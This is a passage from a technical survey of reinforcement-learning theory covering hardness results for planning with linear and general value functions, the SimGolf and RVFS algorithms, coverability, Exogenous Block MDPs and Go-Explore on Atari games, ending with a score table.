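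Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, proved that OLIVE is not oracle-efficient unless P = NP. The oracles they consider are linear programming, least-squares regression, and a form of classification that finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of examples. They show that OLIVE's optimistic choice is NP-hard even when the MDP is a small table. All three oracles run in polynomial time on tables, so a polynomial number of calls to them would not be enough to make that choice unless P = NP.

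The proof uses 3-SAT, an NP-complete satisfiability problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", each with three variables or negated variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Dann and colleagues turn the formula into an MDP with a start state, one state per clause and two states per variable, one for "true" and one for "false". In each pair of variable states, one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A clause state has seven actions, one for each way of satisfying the clause, and each leads at random to one of the three matching variable states. From the start state, the agent can go to a random clause, choose a variable and go to one of its two states at random, or choose a clause and go to it for a small penalty.

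When OLIVE tests its candidates on the two states of a variable, it uses only the average error, so it learns that the two values average 1/2 but not which of them is 1. A candidate can predict a value of 1 for the start only if it gives every clause state a value of 1. For each clause state, this requires giving a value of 1 to three variable states that satisfy the clause. Such a candidate describes an assignment that satisfies the whole formula. OLIVE therefore has to solve 3-SAT to find out whether the highest consistent prediction is 1.

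The MDP itself is easy to solve. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, it has 601 states, and backward induction needs fewer than 10,000 look-ups. Running a learner inside a model can therefore be much harder than the planning problem the learner is meant to solve. The learner can also see from the episodes which variable states give a reward, so if it recorded rewards in a table, it would soon have all the information it needs.

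OLIVE's description doesn't specify how to choose between equally optimistic candidates, or between several steps with large errors. The proof assumes the least favourable choices, so the theorem is a worst-case result in this respect too.

Optimism can require less computation than this. UCB-VI adds a separate bonus to every table entry, so one backward induction finds the most optimistic policy. OLIVE has to find a policy and its values together, under constraints that are averages over many states.

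Dann and colleagues' algorithm, VALOR, avoids this by optimising policies and values separately. It handles problems with M hidden states and deterministic transitions, even if the agent sees only random images of those states. VALOR explores the tree of action sequences depth first. At each new branch, a linear programme computes the highest and lowest values that the remaining value functions allow there. If the two are nearly equal, VALOR skips the branch.

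VALOR is oracle-efficient, but its sample bound is M³ × H⁸ × A/ε⁵, up to logarithmic factors. With M = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is a billion times OLIVE's bound. Using more samples to save computation can be worthwhile, but a billion times more would be too many if the bound were tight.

### Learners that need a planner

OLIVE works with value functions and never has to plan in a model. Many model-based learners instead estimate the transition probabilities and solve a planning problem in every round.

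*Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that has several imperfect simulators and assumes that the real environment is a weighted mixture of them. In each round it picks, from the mixtures consistent with its data, the one whose optimal policy would earn the most reward, and tries that policy in the real environment. If the policy earns less than expected, it uses the new data to rule out some of the weights. With five simulators, fixed proportions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula allows at most 63 rounds.

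But to compute the optimal policy's expected reward in even one mixture, the learner has to solve a planning problem in a large state space, and there are infinitely many mixtures to compare. Modi and colleagues describe their algorithm as only statistically efficient. Theorists often deal with such planning problems by assuming a planning oracle, a routine that returns an optimal policy for any model and counts as one step.

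This assumption is reasonable for studying how much real-world data a learner needs, but it makes the argument circular for planning. If the model is known, only one mixture is possible, and the learner begins by calling the oracle on that model. The oracle's answer already solves the original problem.

### A logical formula as an MDP

The theorem about OLIVE leaves open whether a better algorithm could be efficient in both samples and computation. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under one natural assumption no algorithm can, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may sometimes wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes". Most theorists believe RP is smaller than NP.

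Kane and colleagues study problems in which V* and Q* are both linear in d known features, transitions are deterministic, there are only two or three actions, and the algorithm can query any state. TensorPlan can solve these problems with a polynomial number of samples because there are few actions, and an algorithm by Du and others can do so for any number of actions if it can look up all the features in advance. Kane and colleagues show that finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum still takes more than polynomial time. This difference between the samples and the time required is called a computational-statistical gap.

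The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution into an MDP. A state consists of an assignment and the number of steps taken so far. The agent starts with every variable false. In each state, each of the three actions flips a different variable in the first clause that the assignment does not satisfy. The episode ends when the assignment satisfies the formula or after H steps.

Take this formula with four variables:

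(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₄)

The fourth clause is short for "not x₃" three times, so all its actions flip x₃. It forces x₃ to be false. The first two clauses then force x₂ to be true, the third forces x₁ to be true, and the last forces x₄ to be true. The shortest route to this solution takes three flips:

| Steps taken | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | First unsatisfied clause | Wrong variables | Next flip |
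|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F, F, F, F | x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | 3 | x₁ |
| 1 | T, F, F, F | not x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | 2 | x₂ |
| 2 | T, T, F, F | not x₁ or not x₂ or x₄ | 1 | x₄ |
| 3 | T, T, F, T | None | 0 | None |

The solution satisfies the selected clause and the current assignment does not, so at least one of the clause's variables must have the wrong value. An agent that knows the solution can therefore always get closer to it by correcting such a variable, but without the solution it can't tell which variables are wrong.

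The only reward comes at the end. If the episode ends after l steps with k wrong variables, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability

(1 − (l + k)/(H + v))^r

and 0 otherwise. Here v is the number of variables, and r is a whole number that the proof chooses. A correct flip increases l by 1 and reduces k by 1, so l + k stays the same. The formula therefore gives V* in every state. With r = 2 and H = 16, the start state is worth (1 − 3/20)² = 0.72. A wrong flip increases l + k by 2, so if the agent flips x₃ first, the value drops to (1 − 5/20)² = 0.56.

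V* is linear. If true is written as 1 and false as −1, the number of wrong variables is (v − w · w*)/2, where w is the current assignment and w* is the solution. This number is linear in w*, so V* is a polynomial of degree r in the entries of w*. For r = 2, it is a linear combination of 21 numbers: the constant 1, the four entries of w* and their 16 products. These numbers are the unknown weights θ. Their coefficients are the features, which a program can compute from the current assignment and the step number without knowing the solution. Q* is linear too, because the value of an action is the value of the state it leads to.

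A fast planner for such MDPs would also solve formulas quickly, because one could run it on the MDP, follow the policy it returns and check the final assignment. In the example, a policy within 1/4 of the optimum earns at least 0.47, but an episode that runs out of time has at most a 2% chance of a reward, so the policy has to reach the solution.

The construction allows only one solution because V* measures the distance to a single assignment. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that a fast randomised algorithm for satisfiability would imply NP = RP even if it worked only on formulas with at most one solution.

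Hardness under such a strong assumption carries over to weaker ones. For example, an algorithm that needs only Q* to be linear must also work when V* and Q* are both linear, which includes these MDPs. The same holds for algorithms that need only a general class of functions containing Q*, and for those restricted to a local simulator or ordinary episodes. The hardness does not carry over to stronger assumptions. For example, Confident MC-LSPI plans in polynomial time if every policy has linear values.

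### Rewards that the proof cannot compute

Using the planner to solve a formula is difficult because the reward after a failed episode depends on the number of wrong variables, which nobody can compute without the solution. Kane and colleagues' simulator therefore returns 0 after every failed episode.

This works because the planner almost certainly cannot notice the difference. They set H to v^r, so the true probability of a reward after a failed episode is at most v^(r − r²). With 100 variables and r = 8, this is 10^−112. The proof considers planners that run for at most v^(r²/4) steps, or 10^32 in this case, so the chance that such a planner would ever have seen one of these rewards is at most 10^−80. Without one, the simulator and the true MDP give it exactly the same data. (The four-variable example is too small for this, since a planner could see a reward after about 44 failed episodes.)

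The theorem therefore applies to planners that sample rewards, but the proof does not extend to planners that can read the model's code. The code of the true MDP must contain the solution in some form, since it computes the number of wrong variables. A planner that can read the exact probability of a reward after a failed episode can work out how many variables are wrong.

A planner that knows the expected rewards can also use them in place of the random ones, which removes all randomness and leaves V* and Q* unchanged. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that Wen and Van Roy's algorithm solves the noiseless problem in time on the order of d × H. This version of the problem is therefore easy for a planner that can read expected rewards. It is also easy with a simulator whose transitions and rewards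 are deterministic to begin with, provided that V* and Q* are linear.

Neither result settles the question if the code doesn't show the expected rewards, for example because a long program turns random numbers into rewards. The hardness results for models written as rules cover planners that read the code, but they don't assume linear values.

### Exponential time, and linear values for only some policies

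Assuming NP ≠ RP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The 2023 paper also uses a stronger conjecture, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can solve the linear planning problem with three actions in time exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The best known algorithms take time of about exp(min(d, √H)), so the exact exponent remains open.

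The 2022 construction could not give an exponential bound, because increasing r shrinks the rewards after failed episodes but also adds features. In the new MDP, each variable comes up once per round. Each round multiplies the final reward by a factor that shrinks as the agent flips more variables in that round. The agent must flip many variables per round until it has almost solved the formula. After many rounds, the expected reward is exponentially small in v.

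The number of features stays at about 2v⁴ because at most two of these factors depend on the unknown solution. To ensure there are always enough variables to flip, the proof uses formulas that either have a solution or leave a fixed share of clauses unsatisfied under every assignment.

The bound matters only for large problems. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is e^10, or about 22,000 operations, when d and H are both 10,000. When both are 100 million, it is e^100, or about 10^43.

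In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) assume that values are linear for every policy in a given set, but not necessarily for policies outside it. The planner only has to find a policy nearly as good as the best one in the set.

One of the policy sets contains all greedy policies, which take the action with the largest weighted sum of some given features. For this set, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one is NP-hard, even with a global simulator. The other set contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour those with larger sums. For this second set, the randomised exponential time hypothesis implies that the computation grows roughly as exp(d^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

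This is consistent with Confident MC-LSPI. Although the algorithm runs only greedy policies, its guarantee also relies on the assumption for the policies of an imaginary planner used in the proof, and those policies need not be greedy in the features.

### Whether the hard cases matter in practice

All these theorems concern the worst case. Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, satisfiability solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables, and planning problems from a warehouse or a game may be just as manageable. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about lower bounds on sample complexity, which they call "fairly pathological". With 100 variables and r = 8, the hard MDPs in the 2022 construction also have up to 2 × 10^16 features, far more than anyone would use in a linear model.

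That is a good reason not to read the theorems as predictions about typical problems, but it guarantees nothing about any particular one. Proving that a planner is efficient requires assuming more than linear V* and Q*, and several such assumptions are known to be enough.

One assumption is that the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in known features. Modi and colleagues note that learners for this case are efficient in both samples and computation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a sample bound on the order of d³H⁴/ε² for one of them, an optimistic, least-squares form of value iteration. The assumption is strong because it implies that every policy has linear values.

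In their 2022 paper, Kane and colleagues suggest another, a minimum gap between the value of the best action and the value of every other action. In their construction, a wrong flip lowers the value by at most 2r/(H + v). This bound is 0.2 in the four-variable example, but less than 2 × 10^−15 with 100 variables and r = 8. Requiring a gap of 0.01 in every state would therefore exclude all the large instances.

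A gap also helps the planner directly. Once its estimates are accurate enough to identify the best action in later states, it can follow those actions in the simulator, and the total reward it collects is an unbiased sample of Q*. The planner by Li and others relies on such a gap. It takes more work as the gap shrinks, so it helps little in problems where many actions are almost equally good.

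## Planning with general function classes: SimGolf and RVFS

Most efficient planners for large state spaces so far assume that values are linear in known features. For an agent that sees camera images, nobody knows such features in advance, so practitioners train neural networks instead. Confident MC-LSPI does not extend directly to networks, because it builds its core set with a test on feature vectors. Mhammedi and colleagues developed two algorithms, SimGolf and RVFS ("Recursive Value Function Search"), for general classes of value functions. A class is any set of candidate functions, such as all the functions a network of a given size can represent.

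Both algorithms use a local simulator. SimGolf needs relatively few simulator calls, but nobody knows how to do the rest of its computation efficiently. RVFS replaces that computation with standard optimisation, but it requires stronger assumptions and many more calls.

### Coverability

Planning can be inefficient even when the function class is small and contains Q*. The binary tree with one rewarding leaf has only 2^H possible Q* functions, one for each leaf, so the logarithm of the number of candidates is less than H. The planner still has to check a sizeable share of the leaves, because data from one policy doesn't help it evaluate the others.

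Xie and others introduced coverability to exclude such cases. Let d_h^π(x, a) be the probability that policy π is in state x at step h and takes action a. The coverability coefficient is

C = max_h min_μ max_{π, x, a} d_h^π(x, a) / μ(x, a)

In words, each step has a single probability distribution μ over state-action pairs such that no policy's probability of visiting a pair is more than C times that pair's probability under μ. The algorithm does not need μ as an input.

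Suppose a robot moves between ten rooms and sees only images from its camera. Each room can produce countless images, but each image can come from only one room. Theorists call this a Block MDP, with the rooms as hidden states. Let μ pick a room at random, then an image from that room, then one of two actions at random. If room s produces image x with probability p(x | s), then μ gives the pair (x, a) a probability of p(x | s)/20. No policy visits the pair with probability above p(x | s), so C is at most 20, however many images there are. In general, C is at most S × A for S hidden states and A actions.

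In the tree, some policy reaches each leaf with certainty, so μ must give every leaf a probability of at least 1/C, and C is at least 2^H. The same argument applies to any MDP with deterministic transitions and a fixed start. At most C state-action pairs are reachable at each step, and a planner with a local simulator can try them all in C × H calls. Coverability therefore improves on trying every reachable pair only when the transitions or the start are random, as with the images. It gives no useful guarantee for a game like Go, where the number of reachable positions is enormous.

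RVFS needs a stronger condition called pushforward coverability, which looks at single transitions instead of whole policies:

C_push = max_h min_μ max_{x, a, x′} P(x′ | x, a) / μ(x′)

Here μ is a distribution over the states at step h, and x and a are a state and an action at the previous step. In the building with ten rooms, C_push is at most 10. C is never more than A × C_push, but C_push can be far larger than C. Suppose the camera also sees a television that plays one of a million films, each with its own frames. The robot can't influence the television, so μ can weight frames by their natural frequency, and C is still at most 20. But the current frame determines the next one, so for C_push, μ must give each of the million possible next frames a probability of at least 1/C_push. C_push is therefore at least a million.

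### The double-sampling problem

SimGolf builds on GOLF, a learner for ordinary episodes. Like OLIVE, GOLF removes candidates that violate the Bellman equation and acts on the most optimistic one that remains. OLIVE tests the average Bellman error, in which an error of +0.3 in some states can cancel an error of −0.3 in others. Mhammedi and colleagues report that Xie and others proved this test insufficient under coverability. GOLF therefore tests the average of the squared error,

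(g(x, a) − the average of [r + the largest g(x′, a′) over all actions a′])²

where the inner average is over the random reward and next state.

An ordinary episode provides only one next state for each state it visits, which can make the test favour a wrong candidate over Q*. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads, with equal probability, to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Q* correctly gives the action a value of 0.5. A wrong candidate gives it 0.6 and both next states 0.5, so its error is 0.1. If the learner uses a single sampled next state instead of the average, the squared difference is always 0.25 for Q*, because the sampled value is either 1 or 0, but only 0.01 for the wrong candidate.

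The extra 0.25 is the variance of the next state's value. An unbiased estimate of the squared error requires at least two independent next states from the same state, which is why this is called the "double-sampling problem". GOLF avoids the problem by estimating the average with regression, but this works only under Bellman completeness (applying one step of value iteration to any candidate must give a function in the class).

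SimGolf instead resets the simulator and draws K next states for the same state and action. Averaging over the K draws divides the variance by K. With K = 100, the squared difference for Q* falls to about 0.0025 on average, while the wrong candidate's stays at 0.01. The same draws can be used for every candidate, since they don't depend on the candidate.

### How SimGolf explores

SimGolf keeps a confidence set of candidates, which at first is the whole class, and repeats four steps:

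1. Choose the candidate g in the confidence set that predicts the highest value, averaged over the start states seen so far.
2. Simulate one episode in which the agent always takes the action with the highest g.
3. Return to each of the H state-action pairs in the episode and draw K rewards and next states there.
4. For every candidate and every step of the horizon, add up the squared differences over all episodes so far. Keep the candidates for which all H sums are below a threshold proportional to log|Q|, where |Q| is the number of candidates in the class.

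After N episodes, SimGolf returns one of its N policies at random. The policy is executable, because it only has to evaluate g.

As with OLIVE, if a policy's return is lower than its candidate predicts, the policy must visit states where the candidate has Bellman errors. The candidate's errors on all earlier data are small, so earlier policies must have rarely reached these states.

Coverability limits how often this can happen. Once earlier policies' combined visits to a state reach C times its weight under μ, no new policy can visit that state more than they already have in total. Any candidate with a large error there would already have failed the test. The total shortfall over N episodes therefore grows only as H × √(C × N × log|Q|), and the average shortfall falls to ε after about C × H² × log|Q|/ε² episodes.

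K has to be about N/log|Q| to keep the leftover variance below the threshold. Since SimGolf makes N × H × K calls, the bound is

H⁵ × C² × log|Q|/ε⁴ calls

up to constants and further logarithms. With C = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10^11 × log|Q|. A small network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^16,000 functions, whose natural logarithm is about 11,000. That makes about 10^15 calls. A thousand computers making a million calls per second each could do this in two weeks.

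### Why SimGolf alone gives a planner nothing

The two-week estimate leaves out the first step, in which SimGolf must find the most optimistic candidate in the confidence set before every episode. Going through 2^16,000 candidates is impossible. Standard optimisation methods aren't guaranteed to find it either, because each squared difference contains the candidate's values at two successive steps and a maximum over actions. The set of candidates that pass the test is generally not convex, so a search that only makes small improvements can get stuck. In the formula for the computation needed to run a learner inside a model, N × H × c is manageable, and the difficulty lies entirely in L.

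Mhammedi and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can do this kind of optimistic search efficiently, and the known hardness results don't settle the question. The hardness proof for OLIVE uses the fact that average errors can cancel. The satisfiability reduction by Kane and colleagues applies to every algorithm, but its transitions are deterministic. If C were polynomial in that construction, a planner could list all reachable states and solve the formula. The hard instances must therefore have a very large C, unless NP = RP. So an efficient planner that assumes only coverability and a class containing Q* may still exist.

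### The recursion in RVFS

RVFS learns state values and does not use optimism. To choose an action, it tries every action many times in the simulator, averages the reward plus the estimated value of the next state for each one, and takes the action with the highest average.

For each step h, RVFS keeps a value estimate V̂_h and a core set of state-action pairs from the step before. When it works on step h, it does the following:

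1. Roll out: starting from each pair in the core set for h, simulate the current policy to the end of the episode, many times.
2. Test for distribution shift: in every state on the way, check for each action whether the value estimate for the next step is reliable.
3. Extend the core set: if a check fails, add that state and action to the core set of the step concerned. Then call the same procedure for that step and for each earlier step back to h + 1, and start the tests again.
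4. Refit: once every check passes, sample next states from the core pairs for h, estimate the policy's return from each by simulation, and fit V̂_h to the results by least squares.

The outermost call tests the policy from the start of the episode. When all of its checks pass, RVFS stops.

"Distribution shift" means that a new policy reaches states unlike those the values were fitted on. To detect it, RVFS considers all functions in the class that nearly match V̂ on the data from the core set. If two of these functions give a new state different values, the data does not determine that state's value. Suppose the core set covers the kitchen and the hallway, and a rollout reaches the workshop. V̂ gives the workshop a value of 0.8, but another function that fits the kitchen and hallway data equally well gives it 0.2. The check fails, and RVFS adds the action that led to the workshop to the core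 set. Confident MC-LSPI's test on u has the same purpose for linear functions.

Pushforward coverability keeps the core sets small. Each new pair must lead to states where two functions disagree, even though they agree on the states that follow all earlier pairs. Since μ covers the outcomes of every action, this can happen only about C_push × H/τ times per step, where τ is the smallest disagreement that fails the check.

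RVFS also does not need optimism to find better actions, because it checks every action in the states it visits, including those its policy would not take. If all the estimates are accurate, the action that looks best is nearly the best. AlphaZero's search, however, does not test whether its network is reliable in an unfamiliar position. Mhammedi and colleagues present RVFS as a counterpart to programs like AlphaZero, but with a proof, and note that it resembles Go-Explore, a game-playing system that returns to promising saved states.

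### What RVFS assumes and what it computes

The rollouts in the last step measure the value of the current policy, which may differ from V*. The class must contain a function that fits these measurements, and RVFS has a guarantee under either of two assumptions that ensure this:

- The class contains V*, and in every state the best action beats all others by a fixed gap. As in the planner by Li and others, the gap ensures that the policy's returns eventually become samples of V*.
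- The class contains the value function of every policy. Near-optimal policies are in fact enough for the proof.

The first assumption excludes problems with ties between actions. The second is a nonlinear version of the assumption behind Confident MC-LSPI.

In return, the computation is much simpler than SimGolf's. The refit is a least-squares regression. For the test, RVFS finds the function with the highest or lowest total value on some new states, subject to a limit on the squared differences between its values on the old states and fixed numbers. This problem is convex in the function's values. If the functions are linear in some features, standard methods solve it efficiently. For a neural network, the problem is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may work well but is not guaranteed to.

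The bound on simulator calls is

C_push⁸ × H²³ × A/ε¹³

With C_push = H = 10, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 × 10^44 calls, ignoring constants and logarithms. A computer making a billion calls per second would take 6 × 10^27 years to make them.

The exponents are so large because RVFS samples inside other sampling loops. A final loss of about ε requires τ to be about ε/H, or 0.01 in this case. The sample sizes in the paper's pseudocode then give the following orders of magnitude, if we count one refit for every pair that joins a core set:

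| Loop | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Refits | M × H | 10^5 |
| Core pairs in each refit | M = C_push × H²/ε | 10^4 |
| Next states sampled from each pair | n = M² × H/ε | 10^10 |
| Rollouts from each next state | n² | 10^20 |
| Steps in each rollout | H | 10 |
| Actions tried at each step | A | 2 |
| Samples of each action | (H/ε)² | 10^4 |
| Product | C_push⁸ × H²³ × A/ε¹³ | 2 × 10^44 |

The result is an upper bound on the number of samples RVFS needs. The proof uses worst-case sample sizes throughout, and a practical version might need far fewer samples. For example, 10^20 rollouts from a single state are many more than anyone would use to estimate one average. Mhammedi and colleagues leave experiments to future work, so their paper provides no evidence of how RVFS performs in practice.

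The theorem does establish a polynomial bound for RVFS. In the same setting, sparse sampling needs about a million samples per action, so its tree has (2 × 10^6)^10, or about 10^63, leaves. Doubling the horizon multiplies the RVFS bound by about 8 million but more than squares the size of the tree.

### Imitation turns the result into an executable policy

RVFS's policy calls the simulator at every step, 20,000 times by the figures in the table. To get a policy that runs without the simulator, Mhammedi and colleagues add behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. They run the RVFS policy in the simulator and record the action it takes in each state. They then search a class of policies, such as neural networks that map images to actions, for one that reproduces these choices.

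If the copy departs from the original in a share p of episodes, it loses at most p × H on average, because the total reward in an episode is at most H. The pseudocode for a variant of RVFS uses 8H² × log(4H|Π|/δ)/ε recorded episodes, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With H = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million policies, that is about 160,000 episodes, which is negligible next to what RVFS itself requires.

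Under the gap assumption, the policy class must contain the optimal policy. Without a gap, it must contain, for every policy, the improved policy that takes the best first action and then follows the original policy. Theorists call this requirement policy completeness.

A class of value functions is not a substitute for this. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) shows that a class containing the expert's action values is not enough to learn from recorded demonstrations unless the recordings cover additional states, but it is enough if the learner can ask the expert what to do in states the learner itself reaches. In a simulator, the expert is a program that the planner can query, so a planner could use this kind of imitation too.

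### Exogenous Block MDPs

The robot with the television in view is an example of an Exogenous Block MDP. The hidden state has an endogenous part, here the room, which responds to the agent's actions, and an exogenous part, here the film, which changes on its own. The agent sees an image produced by both parts, but the reward depends only on the endogenous part. The learner has a class Φ of decoders, functions that assign a hidden state to every image, and one of them always identifies the room correctly.

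These problems are hard for most learners because the irrelevant part can be arbitrarily complex and its next state depends on its earlier ones. Bellman completeness, for example, fails because a wrong decoder may respond to the film instead of the room. The average of its predictions for the next image then depends on the plot, and the class may contain no function that describes this dependence. Earlier algorithms for ordinary episodes required deterministic endogenous transitions, or observations in which the relevant state is a few of the coordinates.

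SimGolf needs neither restriction. C is at most S × A, where S now counts only the endogenous states. A class containing Q* is easy to build by combining every decoder with every table of values. The bound becomes H⁵ × S³ × A³ × log|Φ|/ε⁴. This was the first proof that a learner with resets can solve general Exogenous Block MDPs with polynomially many samples.

For RVFS, the exogenous part must not be too predictable. Mhammedi and colleagues require that any two exogenous states occur in succession at most C_exo times as often as they would if they were independent. If the television shows random noise, C_exo is 1. If it plays one of a million equally likely films, C_exo is a million, because each frame determines the next.

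When two actions are almost equally good, small estimation errors decide which one looks better. These errors may depend on the film, in which case the policy does too, and its value function may no longer be in the class. The variant RVFS^exo therefore rounds the estimated values to a grid with a random offset. Estimates of 0.501 and 0.502 will usually round to the same number, and the algorithm then picks the action that comes first in a fixed order. With constant probability, the resulting policy does not depend on the film anywhere, so the algorithm repeats the whole procedure several times and keeps the best policy.

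The rounding removes the need for a gap but raises the bound on the number of calls to C_exo⁸ × S⁸ × H³⁶ × A⁹/ε²⁶. Even if the television shows pure noise (C_exo = 1), the bound is about 5 × 10^72 calls for ten rooms, two actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

### Resets do not rescue learners that have only a policy class

Many practical methods train a policy directly, without a class of value functions guaranteed to contain Q*. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' impossibility result applies to such learners even if they have a global simulator. In their theorem, the class has 2^H policies and satisfies policy completeness, and the coverability coefficient, here counted over states, is only 2. A deterministic algorithm still needs a number of samples exponential in H to return a policy from the class within 1/8 of the optimum.

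The construction is a combination lock whose states appear as images. At each step, the "on track" state can appear as any of 2^H images and the "dead end" state as any of 2^(2H), and the learner doesn't know which images belong to which state. In the original lock, an optimistic learner recognises the dead end when it sees it again. Here nearly every image is new, and resetting to one does not reveal whether it is on track. A global simulator lets the learner name any image, but with 20 steps, only about one image in a million is on track. The learner can do little better than try the million button sequences one by one.

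This does not contradict SimGolf's theorem, because a class containing Q* must include a function that distinguishes on-track images from dead ends. If the class must cover every possible assignment of images, log|Q| is exponential in H, and so is SimGolf's bound. A small class of value functions therefore contains information about the images that a small class of policies may lack.

The learner can also be given varied starting states for every step, such as positions from recorded games. Krishnamurthy and colleagues again prove an exponential lower bound when the learner has these states but no local simulator and the class may not contain the optimal policy. In a follow-up, *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Li (2026) used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro to settle the case in which the class does contain it. The required number of episodes is still exponential in H if the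 starting states cover every state that any policy can reach. If they also cover the outcomes of each individual action, as in pushforward coverability, the number is exponential only in √H.

Li's algorithm for this case divides the horizon into √H blocks and learns them from last to first. Within a block, it tries random action sequences, so each additional step multiplies the number of trials needed by A. Errors can grow by a factor of C_push from one block to the next. Using longer blocks therefore requires more trials but limits error growth, and blocks of √H steps balance the two.

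Combining both kinds of access is much more powerful. For Block MDPs, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples if the starting states cover the outcomes of every action. The algorithm doesn't need a decoder class, and the policy class doesn't have to contain an optimal policy. It builds a small tabular MDP, called a policy emulator, in which every policy in the class has nearly the same value as in the real problem. A planner with a simulator and a good collection of saved states has both kinds of access.

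### Which optimisation routines a learner needs

RVFS is efficient if its optimisation routine is, but a weaker routine might be enough. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) looked for the weakest routine that makes exploration in Block MDPs possible in polynomial time. Exploration here means finding a set of policies that reaches every hidden state about as often as any policy can.

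Regression can involve one context or two. In one-context regression, the program predicts a number from one image, and the number's true average depends only on the hidden state behind that image, as when the program estimates a value function. In two-context regression, the average depends on the hidden states behind two images, as when the program estimates how likely one image is to follow another.

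Two-context regression is provably both sufficient and necessary for a learner restricted to ordinary episodes, under a mild condition on the decoder class. It is necessary in the sense that any such efficient learner could be turned into an efficient program for this regression. Earlier work had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that one-context regression is not always enough.

With resets, one-context regression, which takes a single image as input, is enough. The learner can store a list of earlier images, return to each one many times and sample what follows. It then trains a program to predict, from the new image alone, which stored image and action produced it. Images of the same hidden state lead to the same predictions, so the learner can group them and reward itself for reaching each group. Without resets, the learner needs to judge whether a pair of images is a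 real transition, so the regression must take both images as input.

Resets can therefore save computation as well as samples, which matters for planning because a planner can always reset its model. Rohatgi and Foster also note that RVFS requires a stronger routine than theirs, one that finds the best fit even when no function in the class explains the data. But their algorithm is specific to Block MDPs. For low-rank MDPs, a broader family in which transition probabilities are products of unknown features, they give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding simple regression is not enough, even with resets.

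### The conjecture about resets and samples

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that a learner without resets cannot match SimGolf. They expect that coverability and a class containing Q* are not enough to learn from ordinary episodes with polynomially many samples. They reason by analogy with learning from a fixed data set, where a class containing Q* and data with good coverage are known to be insufficient.

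The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) still assumes Bellman completeness for online learning under coverability. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that learning from a fixed data set can fail even with Bellman completeness if the data covers only part of the problem. That result is related to the analogy but does not apply to a learner that collects its own data. Rohatgi and Foster's separation concerns computation, not the number of samples.

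If the conjecture is true, a planner built from an online learner that only plays episodes from start to finish would sometimes need more than polynomially many simulator calls under these assumptions. SimGolf solves the same problems with polynomially many calls by resetting the simulator.

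## Reinforcement learning on exact simulators: Go-Explore and AlphaProof

SimGolf and RVFS came with proofs but no experiments. Researchers had already used resets in practice, most famously on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids skulls and collects keys. The game rarely awards points. Picking up the first key takes about 70 decisions (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*), and random actions almost never get that far.

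The game runs in an emulator, a program that reproduces the Atari 2600 console. The emulator can save and reload its state, so it is a local simulator. Most learning agents don't use this feature and play every episode from the start.

### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) introduced an algorithm built around resets, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. They argue that earlier agents failed because the agents forgot how to reach promising places and because their own random actions threw them off course on the way back. An agent that acts at random 5% of the time gets through 70 decisions without a random one in only 3% of attempts.

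Go-Explore keeps an archive of saved states and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Reset the emulator to that state.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. Save every state that looks new. If a state looks like one in the archive but has a higher score or took fewer steps to reach, replace the old one.

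Go-Explore identifies new screens by shrinking each screen to a small grey image and grouping identical images into a "cell". As it runs, the program adjusts the image size and the number of grey levels so that recent screens spread evenly over a reasonable number of cells. Otherwise, the images could be so coarse that new screens go undetected, or so fine that nearly every screen counts as new and the archive becomes unmanageable.

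This phase produces sequences of actions, which work only if the emulator responds exactly the same way every time. In the standard test it does not, because it repeats the agent's previous action with probability 25%. Go-Explore's second phase therefore trains a policy from the recorded sequences, using a method from OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*. Training starts from a state near the end of a recording. Each time the agent learns to do well from the starting point, that point moves back a little, until the agent can play the whole game.

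The table gives average scores in the standard test for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a jungle game in which most agents never score a point:

| Player | Resets in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier agent | No | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
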